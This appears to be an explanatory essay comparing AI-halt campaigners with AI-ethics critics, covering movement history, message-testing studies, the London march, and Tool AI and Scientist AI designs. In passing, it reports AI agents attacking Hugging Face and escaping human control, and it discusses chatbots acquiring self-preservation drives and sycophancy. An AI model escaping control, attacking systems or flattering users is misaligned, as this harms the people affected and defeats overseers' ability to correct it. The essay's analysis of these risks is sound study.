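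Some people outside the AI-ethics camp also worry about hype. Konstantinou reports that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI companies, wrote in a review that Yudkowsky and Soares were probably strengthening those companies by "accidentally hyping their wares". But a call for a ban differs from ordinary advertising, because the companies would lose the product if the campaign succeeded. The critics can reply that the companies benefit from the publicity now, even if a ban never comes. That reply was more persuasive when the warnings had not led to a bill. By the autumn of 2026 Congress had one to consider, and Axios described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban.

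### The safety movement's part in founding AGI companies

Critics of the safety movement also hold it responsible for much of the race that some of its members now want to stop. In 2000, Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute, later MIRI, to bring about the singularity. Konstantinou writes that Yudkowsky had declared two years earlier that his first allegiance was "to the Singularity, not humanity". Yudkowsky says he was an accelerationist for several years before he realised that a powerful AI would not be aligned automatically.

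The best-documented link is to DeepMind. Shane Legg, one of its founders, first took superintelligence seriously after hearing Yudkowsky speak. In 2010 Legg and his co-founder Demis Hassabis gave talks at the Singularity Summit, which Yudkowsky organised, and Yudkowsky introduced them to Peter Thiel at a cocktail party in Thiel's townhouse. By Konstantinou's account, Thiel invested $2.25 million and became the company's first major backer. Google later bought DeepMind for between $400 million and $650 million.

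Yudkowsky had already been worried about AI for years when he made the introduction, so youthful enthusiasm cannot explain it. FLI co-founder Jaan Tallinn was an early investor in DeepMind, according to SiliconANGLE's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025), and later invested in Anthropic. At the 2023 event on the race to AGI, transcribed by Truthdig, Gebru complained that effective altruists, whose money had helped build Anthropic, were "preventing me from doing my job".

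The link to OpenAI is looser. Sam Altman once posted that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI, but this was a quip, perhaps meant to tease a critic. It is hard to know how much difference any of the links made, because DeepMind might have found another investor and large companies had their own reasons to build AI. Still, members of the safety movement supplied two of the leading AGI companies with ideas, introductions or money at an early stage, which is much of what Gebru and Torres claim.

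The complaint has spread beyond the critics of TESCREAL. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* reports that Faiz Shakir, an adviser to Sanders, recently accused established AI-safety groups of "coziness around AI development". Gebru calls Sanders a doomer, and his adviser's criticism shows that someone can want a halt and still distrust the older safety organisations.

### Whether the motives matter

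The simplest reply to Torres is that whether a ban is right doesn't depend on what its supporters hope to do afterwards. If superintelligence would kill everyone, governments should prevent it, regardless of Yudkowsky's plans for the sun. Torres and Yudkowsky, for example, both want governments to stop the companies, even though they want opposite futures.

Many halt advocates don't share those plans anyway. Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon and several faith leaders signed FLI's Statement on Superintelligence (Nolan, 2025, *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI*), and it would be a mistake to call them all transhumanists. The Statement gives them other reasons to sign, including economic upheaval and threats to civil liberties (The Decoder, *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*).

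Konstantinou rejects transhumanism and is unsure whether Yudkowsky and Soares are right about extinction, but he would still halt AGI development. He fears that alignment will work, and that powerful systems will then serve a handful of chief executives, investors and military leaders. He also thinks an alliance with halt advocates could split over how likely extinction is, because people who consider it nearly certain may accept war or total surveillance to prevent it, and their partners may not.

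Torres could answer that the celebrities did not write the Statement and will not interpret it. The organisers' aims therefore matter more. Aguirre, who runs FLI, called his essay *Keep the Future Human* and opposes building machines that replace people. *Strange Bedfellows* (2026) reports that FLI's later campaign, "Protect What's Human", has an advertising budget of $8 million. The accompanying Pro-Human AI Declaration also rejects replacement. A slogan doesn't prove what anyone believes, but FLI would find it embarrassing to endorse posthuman successors after spending millions on this one.

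Aguirre would still let humanity hand control to machines someday if people made that choice together. Torres thinks nobody should ever make that choice. But under Aguirre's publicly stated condition, people who agree with Torres would have the chance to refuse.

### When a ban would end and who would decide

If a ban took effect, Torres and Yudkowsky would want inspectors to look for the same forbidden projects, but they would disagree about how long the ban should last. Torres and Stop AI would never lift it. Yudkowsky and Soares would keep it until people, probably enhanced ones, had solved alignment. FLI's Statement would require scientific consensus and public support before the ban was lifted. The AI Futures Project, whose scenario *AI 2027* had been widely read in Washington, proposed in July 2026 to delay superintelligence to 2040 by slowing research and spreading power across more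 companies and countries. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its authors, said the delay would give society "more time to prepare", according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

The difference could matter long before anyone tried to lift a ban. A temporary ban is much more useful if researchers spend the time working on alignment, so its supporters would want governments to fund that work and perhaps to permit experiments on fairly capable systems. Torres explicitly does not want a halt that gives safety research time to catch up. Yudkowsky and Soares would also want research on enhancing human intelligence, which Gebru and Torres would regard as publicly funded eugenics. So the allies would be arguing over budgets within a year or two, even if superintelligence were decades away.

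The legal difference between "permanent" and "until safe" is mainly in who has to act to end the ban, because a later legislature can repeal even a permanent one. A conditional law could let an agency or a panel of scientists end the ban, while a permanent law would require another public vote by legislators. One compromise would allow only a new vote of the legislature to lift the ban, and only after scientists had judged a specific design safe. Yudkowsky and Soares would keep the possibility of building superintelligence someday, and Torres would keep the chance to defeat it in the legislature. The compromise would not satisfy anyone who thinks even a small chance of repeal is too dangerous, as Stop AI probably does.

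The history of DeepMind and Anthropic is most useful to Torres here. Although it is poor evidence against a ban, it shows that people who feared AI could still persuade themselves to help build it, or at least to help those who would. Many of the scientists qualified to judge whether a superintelligence was safe would come from the same movement, and some would have hoped for most of their lives that the answer would be yes. They might be right that a particular machine was controllable, but that would not show whether the public wanted posthuman successors. Of FLI's two conditions, only public support would give people outside the field a say.

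## Extinction warnings and present harms in public campaigns

AI-ethics critics have complained since 2023 that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harms AI already does. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that in summer 2023 the editors of Nature urged people to stop such talk, because "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". If they are right, a successful campaign against superintelligence will leave fewer people to take up the case of, say, a tenant rejected by a faulty screening program. Some halt advocates have since begun to campaign on jobs, children and art, and people in their movement have called this insincere.

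### Do warnings of extinction distract people?

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, University of Zurich political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the complaint that extinction warnings draw public attention away from present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. One group read five short news items about AI as a threat to humanity's survival, a second read about its immediate risks, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines and opening lines in the style of the New York Times so that all the items would have the same tone. Depending on the study, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

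The extinction items did make people take catastrophe more seriously. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. The distraction claim predicts that ratings of immediate harms should have fallen at the same time, but mostly they did not:

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Effect of extinction items | Adjusted p-value |
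|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The adjustment allows for the large number of comparisons, and researchers usually want a value below 0.05. Only the first result meets that threshold, and it contradicts the critics, because people who read about extinction thought AI more capable of immediate harm. The drop of 0.42 in the second study, the only real hint of distraction, narrowly misses the threshold. It did not recur in the larger third study, and the two estimates average to a drop of about 0.15 on a ten-point scale. The paper's title is slightly stronger than its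 results.

A rating scale does not make respondents choose between harms. They can give every harm a nine, whereas a parliamentary committee has limited sitting days and a foundation has limited money. Bender and Hanna's version of the charge was about regulators, whom Hoes and Gilardi did not study. Hoes and Gilardi also measured the effect of five short items, which may differ from that of three years of news coverage.

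Later work has not closed this gap. A review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), treats the experiments as evidence that extinction warnings do not distract individuals, but leaves open whether they affect political agendas, funding and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction charge into steps and questions the causal claim in each. Critics say, for example, that talk of extinction increased hype and investment, which crowded out other concerns. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT both attracted the investment and frightened people. That seems right about the investment, but it does not show how regulators spent their time.

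According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers, such as cyber attacks, disinformation and child sexual exploitation material. The committee itself was evidently still paying attention to present harms, so its warning is weak evidence that policymakers had been distracted.

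Merve Hickok, who runs the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a nonprofit concerned with fairness and accountability, described a different problem in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026). She said money going to opposing camps had polarised the field, with policymakers either embracing "AI safety" or, like the Trump administration, pushing back against it, at a time when AI's effects on civil rights need more attention. Polarisation could harm civil-rights work even if nobody forgot about present harms, because a bill might fail simply for sounding like AI safety. Researchers would have to follow hearings, enforcement budgets and grants for several years to test whether this happens. For now, the claim that extinction warnings distract from present harms looks wrong about the public, and it remains unproven for institutions.

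### From future machines to jobs and children

PauseAI's early demands concerned only machines more powerful than GPT-4, so an employer with a discriminatory hiring program could have gone on using it.

Remmelt Ellen, who helps run a research programme called AI Safety Camp, wanted to start from the other end. In a talk to people in AI safety, Ellen argued that companies need four things to reach AGI, and that existing movements were already trying to restrict each of them:

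- *Data.* Artists, writers and privacy groups were suing companies that had taken their work or personal information.
- *Workers.* Unions were resisting replacement by AI, underpaid data workers were organising, and some researchers were quitting.
- *Uses.* Ethics researchers and safety engineers objected to companies selling one model for every purpose, including medicine and transport.
- *Computing power.* Environmentalists and local residents were protesting against data centres and pollution.

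Ellen would fund all four movements unconditionally. She would begin with data because an artist can trace a copied picture to a particular company, and people fight harder when they know that somebody has harmed them personally. Eventually the campaigns might converge on bans, including one on models that work in more than one domain, which would leave roughly the single-purpose systems that Gebru wants.

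This plan is attractive because nobody has to pretend to share another group's concerns. An illustrator who wins a copyright case slows the companies down even if she has never heard of superintelligence. But the richest companies can afford licences, so her victory might make AGI more expensive without preventing it. Ellen also thought that pollution would be the hardest harm to organise around because it is so diffuse, but that forecast now looks wrong. Emissions may be diffuse, but each data centre has neighbours who can organise against it. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), a post by a technology founder new to AI safety, reports that more than 800 community groups are fighting data centres in 49 American states, and that local opposition stalled over $156 billion of planned construction in 2025.

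The hunger strikes of September 2025 still focused on the risk of catastrophe. Guido Reichstadter of Stop AI began fasting outside Anthropic's San Francisco office on 1 September, taking only water, vitamins and electrolytes, and asked to meet its chief executive, Dario Amodei. A few days later Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, and Denys Sheremet began fasting outside Google DeepMind in London. Trazzi asked DeepMind to stop development if other companies did the same. The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* reported that Trazzi ended his fast on the advice of two doctors after a fainting episode, while the other two continued.

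Reichstadter's demands already mixed the two kinds of harm. He accused Anthropic of risking his children's lives and also wanted it to "remediate the harm that has already been caused". In 2022 he had fasted for 14 days to make the mayor of Miami-Dade declare a climate emergency. Phoebe Thomas Sorgen, a 71-year-old activist who had met him at a protest against immigration policy, joined him outside Anthropic. She mentioned jobs, privacy and the energy that data centres use.

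FLI changed its public language more than the protest groups did. Its 2023 letter had warned of "powerful digital minds". On 9 February 2026 it launched "Protect What's Human", an advertising campaign of up to $8 million that began in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. North Carolina alone accounted for $1.2 million of television, streaming and online advertisements, according to Cardinal & Pine's *NC ad campaign calls for AI regulations to protect what's human* (2026). In the campaign announcement, Anthony Aguirre said AI is "already erasing human jobs" and "influencing young minds in deeply troubling ways" (Hardin, *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*, 2026). One advertisement praised the hands that built America and added that a machine "can't take pride in a hard day's work". Neither Aguirre's statement nor the advertisement's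 script mentioned superintelligence. Megan Garcia, who sued a chatbot company after her 14-year-old son's suicide, spoke for parents.

FLI still promoted its older message and was paying for videos about AI safety, with 30 projects funded by April 2026. ControlAI, a British group that campaigns against superintelligence, sponsored videos with titles such as "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You". One of these videos drew 1.6 million views, while everything on ControlAI's own channel in 2025 and 2026 had drawn about 8,000 in total. Hank Green, though his science channel ran an episode that ControlAI paid for, told the Inquirer that he leaned towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill us.

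PauseAI shifted towards present harms less than its choice of partners might suggest. In *One year of PauseAI UK*, its British branch still describes itself as a movement about human-level and superhuman AI "rather than the current harms of AI". It regards job losses and autonomous weapons as important in themselves and as "a good stepping stone" towards thinking about extinction. After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, the head of PauseAI issued a call to action that did not mention jobs, artists or data centres. PauseAI's *Into the endgame* (2026) warns of a large catastrophe or a loss of control with the next generation of AI, and demands that researchers working on empirical alignment quit at once. By then the division between present and future harms had partly broken down, because AI agents escaping human control had already damaged a company.

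### The London march

Campaigners who warn of extinction and campaigners against present harms marched together through King's Cross in London on 28 February 2026. PauseAI had advertised the event as the "first-ever coalition march of AI activist groups". PauseAI's main partner was Pull the Plug, which wants to halt the harms of current AI products and let citizens' assemblies decide how AI develops. Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, and Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion, had set up Pull the Plug a few months earlier. Assemble, which promotes citizens' assemblies, and Mad Youth Organise also took part.

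About 300 people were there at the peak, and Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day, according to Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!*. But a volunteer writing in Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) recalled "thousands". According to PauseAI (2026), the official demand was that the heads of the leading AI companies publicly support a pause, as Demis Hassabis of DeepMind had already done in principle.

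The speakers covered much more than that. PauseAI's leaders talked about extinction and autonomous weapons, while Rachael Kent, an academic who had won a class action against Apple over its App Store prices, talked about corporate power and hardly mentioned AI. A charity coordinating protests against data centres that weekend supported the march. Three authors and illustrators of picture books brought a flag reading "AI is the thief of everything" that one of them had spent six hours making. They feared that companies would take their work and then replace them. The Extinction Rebellion volunteer, who described herself as a mother and creative worker, was happy to march for a pause and found the mood thoughtful rather than hostile to technology.

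Other marchers liked the combination less. One, who expects superintelligence to kill everyone but is otherwise keen on AI, complained in *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* (2026) of "a sort of generic lefty anti-big-tech thing". The writer joined in with "Pause AI! 'Cause we don't wanna die!" but not with "Stop the slop!", and would probably skip another march that PauseAI organised with a group the writer disliked. Another marcher, sayyesdono, whose views are closer to the ethics camp's, complained in *Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts* of "a lot of AI hype" and called the "doomer" speeches the worst possible basis for a popular front, but found the crowd more promising than the speakers. Each thought the other side had set the tone, which suggests that the organisers shared the platform fairly evenly and that a joint march can put off the most committed people in both camps.

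PauseAI UK considers the march a great success in bringing the camps together, and part of a trend in which attendance at its protests doubles roughly every seven months. Much of that growth came from the partnership. One participant who had looked at the online sign-ups guessed that Pull the Plug brought three people for every one from PauseAI. If so, only about 75 of the 300 marchers came through PauseAI, whose largest British protest a year earlier had drawn fewer than 50. PauseAI's own turnout would then be growing much more slowly than the trend implies.

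Afterwards the marchers sat at tables to discuss their worries and what to do about them. Extinction came first in the final summary, followed by a long list of other concerns. One table reported that the thing its members could all agree on was that people should be able to hide the AI button in apps such as WhatsApp.

A march in San Francisco that July avoided some of these troubles by asking for less. The group Stop the AI Race wanted the head of every major AI company to promise to pause if all the others credibly did the same. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, Sloan (2026) admired the demand and said he would not have joined a march about "AI BAD". Marchers could support that promise without saying whether they feared for their jobs or for the species.

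### Which messages move people

The people who moved towards jobs and children had some evidence on their side. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Extinction came last in every demographic group. They offer three explanations:

1. People push away reminders of their own death.
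2. They underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario in which AI rapidly improves itself feels unreal.
3. They engage best with dangers that they can connect to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

Trippenbach and his colleagues at the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists concerned with AI safety, take the risk of extinction seriously. They point out that the 2023 extinction statement got enormous publicity, but hardly anyone searched online for "AI regulation" afterwards. Searches rose only in August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides connected with chatbots.

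A larger British trial had a similar result for extinction but not for jobs. In March 2026 the Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, had 3,467 adults read about different AI harms and then measured their willingness to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that environmental harm scored 100 on the trial's index, job loss 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. (The index presumably ranks the themes against one another, since a score of 100 can hardly mean that everyone was ready to act.) Anger was the only emotion that predicted action, and more than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. Other research by the same group, which Transformer saw, found that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat, so the issues that frighten people most may not be the ones that get them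 to act.

Job loss may be a weaker campaign theme than FLI assumes in its advertising. Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told workers that AI would transform the economy, with dates ranging from 2026 to 2060. The earlier dates made people slightly more worried but did not significantly change their views on government safety nets, according to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025).

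The trial is more persuasive than the post's comparison of 300 marchers in London with a petition of more than 1,800 signatures that stopped a data centre in a Pennsylvania town. Signing a petition takes less effort than marching, and the residents were objecting to a single building that a local authority could refuse, whereas no council in London could have granted PauseAI's demand.

These studies compare individual themes, but a campaigner can use several together. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) describes focus groups in which conservative and liberal men and women recorded their reactions to messages as they listened. The story that worked with all of them began with jobs, data centres, privacy and harm to children. It then covered OpenAI's agents attacking Hugging Face, followed by catastrophe and AI as a threat in itself, and ended with what government should do.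 Focus groups are small and cannot show that anybody would vote differently, but the result fits Hoes and Gilardi's finding that people can worry more about catastrophe without worrying less about everything else. The Engagious test is also the only one of these message tests done after the attack, which gave campaigners a real example of AI getting out of control.

### Plain talk and borrowed grievances

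Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI thinks much of this research answers the wrong question, at least for politicians. In *The spectre haunting the AI safety community*, from February 2026, he says experts told his group that lawmakers would not listen to talk of extinction and that it should stick to "current issues". ControlAI ignored this advice and, in little more than a year, briefed over 150 British lawmakers, 112 of whom backed its campaign for binding regulation of the most powerful AI. Two debates in the House of Lords followed in January 2026, one about a possible international moratorium on superintelligence. Alfour says most lawmakers had never heard the argument and that persuading them was the easy part of the work.

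These are good figures for a small group. If all the supporters came from the briefings, about three-quarters of the lawmakers it met agreed to sign, although those who accept such a meeting are probably more open to the subject than the rest. A reader of Alfour's post checked the 112 names and found only 35 members of the House of Commons, which has 650. The others sat in the Lords or in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The reader then searched for what five of the 35 had said about AI and found that one had given a speech on superintelligence. For the other four, the reader found either nothing or remarks on subjects such as deepfakes and data centres. A parliamentary motion that month about chatbots' effects on children and mental health got almost as many MPs' signatures, 33.

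The statement also asks for little. It notes that eminent scientists and chief executives have called extinction a priority, says that superintelligence would compromise security, and urges the government to keep its promise of binding regulation. An MP could sign it without wanting a halt. Alfour has therefore shown that politicians will sign a statement that mentions extinction, which his advisers had doubted, but not that they will put political effort into the issue. His results do not contradict the message tests either, because a briefing gives a lawmaker most of an hour with somebody who can answer questions, while an advertisement lasts thirty seconds.

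Alfour also argues that honesty requires people who work on AI policy, and who believe AI may kill everyone, to make that belief abundantly clear. But ControlAI had once campaigned against deepfakes, and Oliver Habryka, who runs the website where Alfour's post appeared, suspected that it had done so in bad faith. He wrote that he would be surprised if ControlAI really thought deepfakes were so terrible, and he supposed that its real purpose was to slow AI down. Alfour replied that most people find it abhorrent to make pornography of someone without consent, and that the campaign had set out its arguments. Habryka also said that strictly regulating AI because of deepfakes would be a very bad idea if there were no danger of extinction.

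FLI's advertisements are harder to call insincere. Aguirre argued at length in a 2025 essay that companies want AGI because it can replace workers, so he did not invent the concern about jobs for television. The advertisements omit the part of his case that many viewers would find strangest, but he has published that part under his own name. A PauseAI volunteer defended the London march in a similar way, arguing that people who fear losing power over their lives to AI already hold a mild version of the extinction argument.

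The new messages have won some support from outside the safety movement. Labour unions signed FLI's Pro-Human AI Declaration, and actors had already backed SB 1047, a Californian bill on catastrophic risk, in 2024. Janet Oganah makes videos about AI and work for an audience that is mostly women, many of them from the African diaspora. After taking part in a creators' fellowship run by people in AI safety, she told the Inquirer that many people may be starting to feel AI's effects "in a completely different way" from the people she met there. The best-known ethics critics have been less welcoming. Bender and Hanna objected to Bernie Sanders's warnings about superintelligence even though he also talked about jobs and the environment.

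A campaign on present grievances can also succeed without bringing a halt any closer. Illustrators might stop campaigning once the companies paid for their pictures, and a town's residents might stop once the data centre moved to the next county. In March 2026 Florida's governor told state agencies to work with FLI on a training course for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI companion apps. These measures may help families, but they don't slow the race to AGI. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* offers a more hopeful precedent in Britain's Online Safety Act, which grew partly out of one girl's death and now covers far more than the content that harmed her. But the paper concedes that the overlap between such laws and the rules needed for the most advanced AI is the "least proven claim" in its argument.

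## Tool AI and well-scoped systems compared

Halt advocates and ethics critics can protest together against AI companies, and both want those companies to build "tools" instead, but they mean different things by the word. Halt advocates mean AI that stays under human control because its developers limit its autonomy and total capability. Ethics critics mean systems that developers build and test for a stated job, and they also ask who benefits from a system and who is harmed by it. A general chatbot that never acts on its own can therefore satisfy halt advocates and still fail the critics' test. Critics may also want to ban a face-recognition system for police, even if it is very narrow.

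### Karnofsky's tool and Branwen's objection

The idea of Tool AI dates back to at least 2012, when Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, assessed Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute as a possible place for donations. The institute expected AGI to be an agent and wanted to work out how to give it friendly goals. Karnofsky thought such a design would have a more than 90 percent chance of ending in disaster, even if a hundred brilliant people had checked it, because nobody could test it first. He questioned whether AGI had to be an agent.

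In Karnofsky's account, an agent and a tool both begin by calculating which action would best achieve some aim given the available data. The agent then carries out the action, whereas the tool displays it, along with its likely results, and leaves the decision to a person. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best one. A driver who dislikes it can pick another, and deceiving the driver would serve no purpose. Karnofsky expected AGI to work this way too, because nearly all software did. If programmers can separate the calculation from the execution, they can build a system that only does the calculation.

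Commenters on *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a repost of this part of his review, soon objected that people would turn tools into agents. One pointed out that people already wanted agents, such as the robot that cleaned the commenter's living room. Another imagined a program that works out how to bring about peace on earth and asks the user to press Enter. Two years later the earth is peaceful, apparently because no people are left. Having a person approve a plan doesn't make it much safer if that person doesn't understand it.

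In his own proposal, Karnofsky suggested that a tool could recommend which data to collect next, and that programmers could drop some of the human reviews once the recommendations had proved reliable. This is sensible, but enough such steps would gradually turn the tool into an agent. He also considered people who might launch an agent to gain power over their rivals, and thought security measures should be used to stop them.

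The essayist Gwern Branwen made the fullest version of the objection in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Part of the objection is economic. If human checking takes up a share *h* of the time a process needs, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/*h* times as fast. A trading firm whose human overseer accounts for half the delay can at best double its speed, and will lose to a firm that has removed the overseer.

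People also become less useful for checking a machine's work as the machine improves. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, teams were increasingly winning because the opposing team's human made a mistake, sometimes only a misclick.

Branwen also argues that agents learn better. DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human Go players, which brought it to professional level. It became superhuman by playing against itself and finding out which moves won. Many other programs improve when they can choose which data to study, how long to compute or which experiment to run next. Branwen concludes that a tool restricted to a fixed dataset will be less intelligent than an agent, as well as slower.

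Branwen's argument about learning is weaker than his economic argument. A program that chooses which part of a picture to examine isn't doing anything in the outside world. AlphaGo learned by acting, yet Aguirre counts it among the least worrying kinds of AI because it can only play Go. A company could therefore train a system as an agent and sell it as a tool. The economic argument is much harder to answer, but it is a prediction about what companies will do if nobody stops them, and Branwen accepts that regulation and fear of disasters could slow the spread of agents. Halt advocates who want Tool AI probably need a law, because customers will not choose it on their own.

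### Drexler's services and Aguirre's gates

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposed that many separate systems could together do everything people expect of a superintelligence. Each would provide a service, such as translation, engineering design or the development of new services. Some would be agents, but with limited tasks. Drexler thought that translation could become superhuman and remain safe, and that a single all-purpose agent would add little of value. Unlike Branwen, he saw little competitive pressure on people to hand strategic decisions to machines. But he accepted that someone could use the services to build a dangerous agent.

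Drexler's proposal is the safety proposal closest to what ethics critics want, because people can judge each service on its own task. But he expected the services eventually to cover nearly every task, and the critics would ask who wanted all of that automated. Large language models have also blurred the division he had in mind. The same model now translates, writes code and answers medical questions, so services that look separate to customers can all come from one general system.

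Aguirre defines Tool AI as AI that lacks the full combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, he describes what companies could still build. The least worrying systems have at most one of the three properties to a high degree, like a bot that bids in auctions, or are as narrow and controllable as AlphaGo. Systems with two are more useful but need careful management. He would allow powerful "oracles" that answer questions without acting, and general systems that are no better than people. Engineers could also combine many components into a highly general and capable system, much as Drexler proposed, provided that people could understand how the parts worked together.

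Aguirre wants people to make the important decisions, and he wants guarantees about whatever a system does by itself. Each guarantee would be a number, such as the probability of a certain failure, with a reason to believe it. Engineers in other safety-critical fields already publish such figures. Asking for them brings Aguirre close to Gebru and Torres's argument about testing, because nobody can calculate how often a machine will fail without knowing what it will do and where. In practice, an autonomous system would need a fairly definite scope to pass Aguirre's test, though a chatbot that only answers questions would not need one.

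He concedes in a note that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. He suggests that developers could train the system to be bad at planning, or build an oracle that avoids questions about what to do. Either approach would make the system less useful. For example, a doctor who asks an oracle about a patient usually wants to know what to do next.

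### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, who signed both the 2023 extinction statement and FLI's call for a prohibition, has tried to design an oracle that would be safe even if it were extremely intelligent. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues divide agency into three parts: intelligence, the range of actions a system can take, and goal-directedness, which means preferring some outcomes to others. They think a system needs all three to escape human control. Their "Scientist AI" would be intelligent but have no goals, and it could only estimate probabilities. One component would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use those theories to estimate how likely an answer is to be true.

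Chatbots learn by imitating human writing and then by earning the approval of human raters. Bengio and his co-authors fear that this teaches them human drives, such as self-preservation, along with a habit of telling people what they want to hear. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out a way to avoid both:

1. Developers relabel the training text. "The drug works" becomes "this author wrote on this date that the drug works". Only such things as direct measurements, proofs and the results of computations count as facts.
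2. A model called the Predictor learns to estimate whether the drug really does work. It treats the author's claim as something to explain and does not learn to repeat it.
3. Training never rewards the Predictor for what happens after people act on its answers, so it has no incentive to steer them.
4. Ordinary code, which people can inspect, takes any actions that are needed. Before the code releases an answer or does anything else, it gets the Predictor's estimate of how much this would raise the odds of harm, and it stops if the increase is above a set limit.

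The paper also proves, under certain assumptions, a limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

*P*(dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*

Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors, before training, in any group of Predictors that fit the data about equally well. *C* is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a million. Bengio and his co-authors argue that *R* is tiny, because a Predictor could cause a catastrophe only by underestimating harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They expect *C* to be small because nothing in the training rewards that pattern.

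These arguments are plausible, but nobody has measured either number for a real system, and the bound is only as reliable as the estimates that go into it. The paper also describes what the relabelling must achieve but gives no finished method. This is a large gap, because someone would have to relabel much of what people have ever written.

Branwen's objection applies here too, because a user could repeatedly ask a Scientist AI what an agent would do to achieve some goal and have another program carry out the answers. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged this in 2025 and proposed that a second copy of the system screen questions and answers for harm. They added that technical measures would not be enough without laws and treaties. The guarantees in the 2026 paper do not cover agents that people build around the Predictor, or people who use honest answers to do harm.

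The system may first be used alongside agents. Bengio's group planned from the start to adapt an existing model as a guardrail in the short term and to train a true Scientist AI later. *AI Safety* (2026) describes the system as a supervisor that would forecast the consequences of an agent's proposed actions, such as installing a software patch. This could make agents much safer but would not replace them.

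Ethics critics would instead object that a Scientist AI is not built for a specific use, since it is supposed to answer any question that has a true or false answer. Its training data would record who wrote each statement, but that does not mean the writers agreed to the use of their work.

### What "well-scoped" means in practice

A well-scoped project starts with particular people who have a problem. Suppose that cassava farmers in one region want to identify crop diseases from photographs taken on their phones. Going by what Gebru, Torres and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues ask for, the developers would do roughly the following:

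- *State the task.* They list the diseases the tool should recognise and say what a farmer will do with the answer.
- *Choose the data.* They collect photographs from farms like the ones where people will use the tool, with the owners' consent, and pay the people who label them properly.
- *Know the users.* Farmers and plant scientists help to decide what the tool should do, including what it should do when it is unsure.
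- *Test for that use.* They try the tool on farms that supplied no photographs, and count missed diseases separately from false alarms, because one mistake lets a disease spread and the other may destroy a healthy crop.

A developer could do all this for a system that should not exist. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues mention software that predicts where crime will occur, which defendants will offend before trial, or which applicants an employer should hire. Each has a specific task, but Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object that companies often build and sell such products without adequate evidence that they work, partly because the developers know too little about the field.

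Good evidence would not always satisfy the critics either. In 2018 Gebru and the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini found that commercial programs for classifying faces by gender made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. Developers can reduce such errors with better data. But in a 2020 New York Times interview, Gebru called for a ban on face recognition because she objected to what police would do with it, and said that people could misuse even a perfect system.

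Engineers can therefore check only part of the critics' standard. They can measure whether a program matches faces correctly, but whether a neighbourhood is better off with it is a political question. Residents may disagree, since some will fear burglars more than they fear the police. The critics want affected people to have a say, but they have no agreed way to decide when those people want different things. Aguirre avoids this problem mostly by leaving it to other laws.

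### Five systems under both standards

Most of the verdicts in this table are inferences from the criteria of each camp.

| System | Tool AI? | Stated use that developers can test? | Acceptable to ethics critics? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-structure model | Yes. It does one task very well and takes no action. | Yes. Laboratories can check the shapes it predicts. | Probably, if its benefits reach more than a few firms. |
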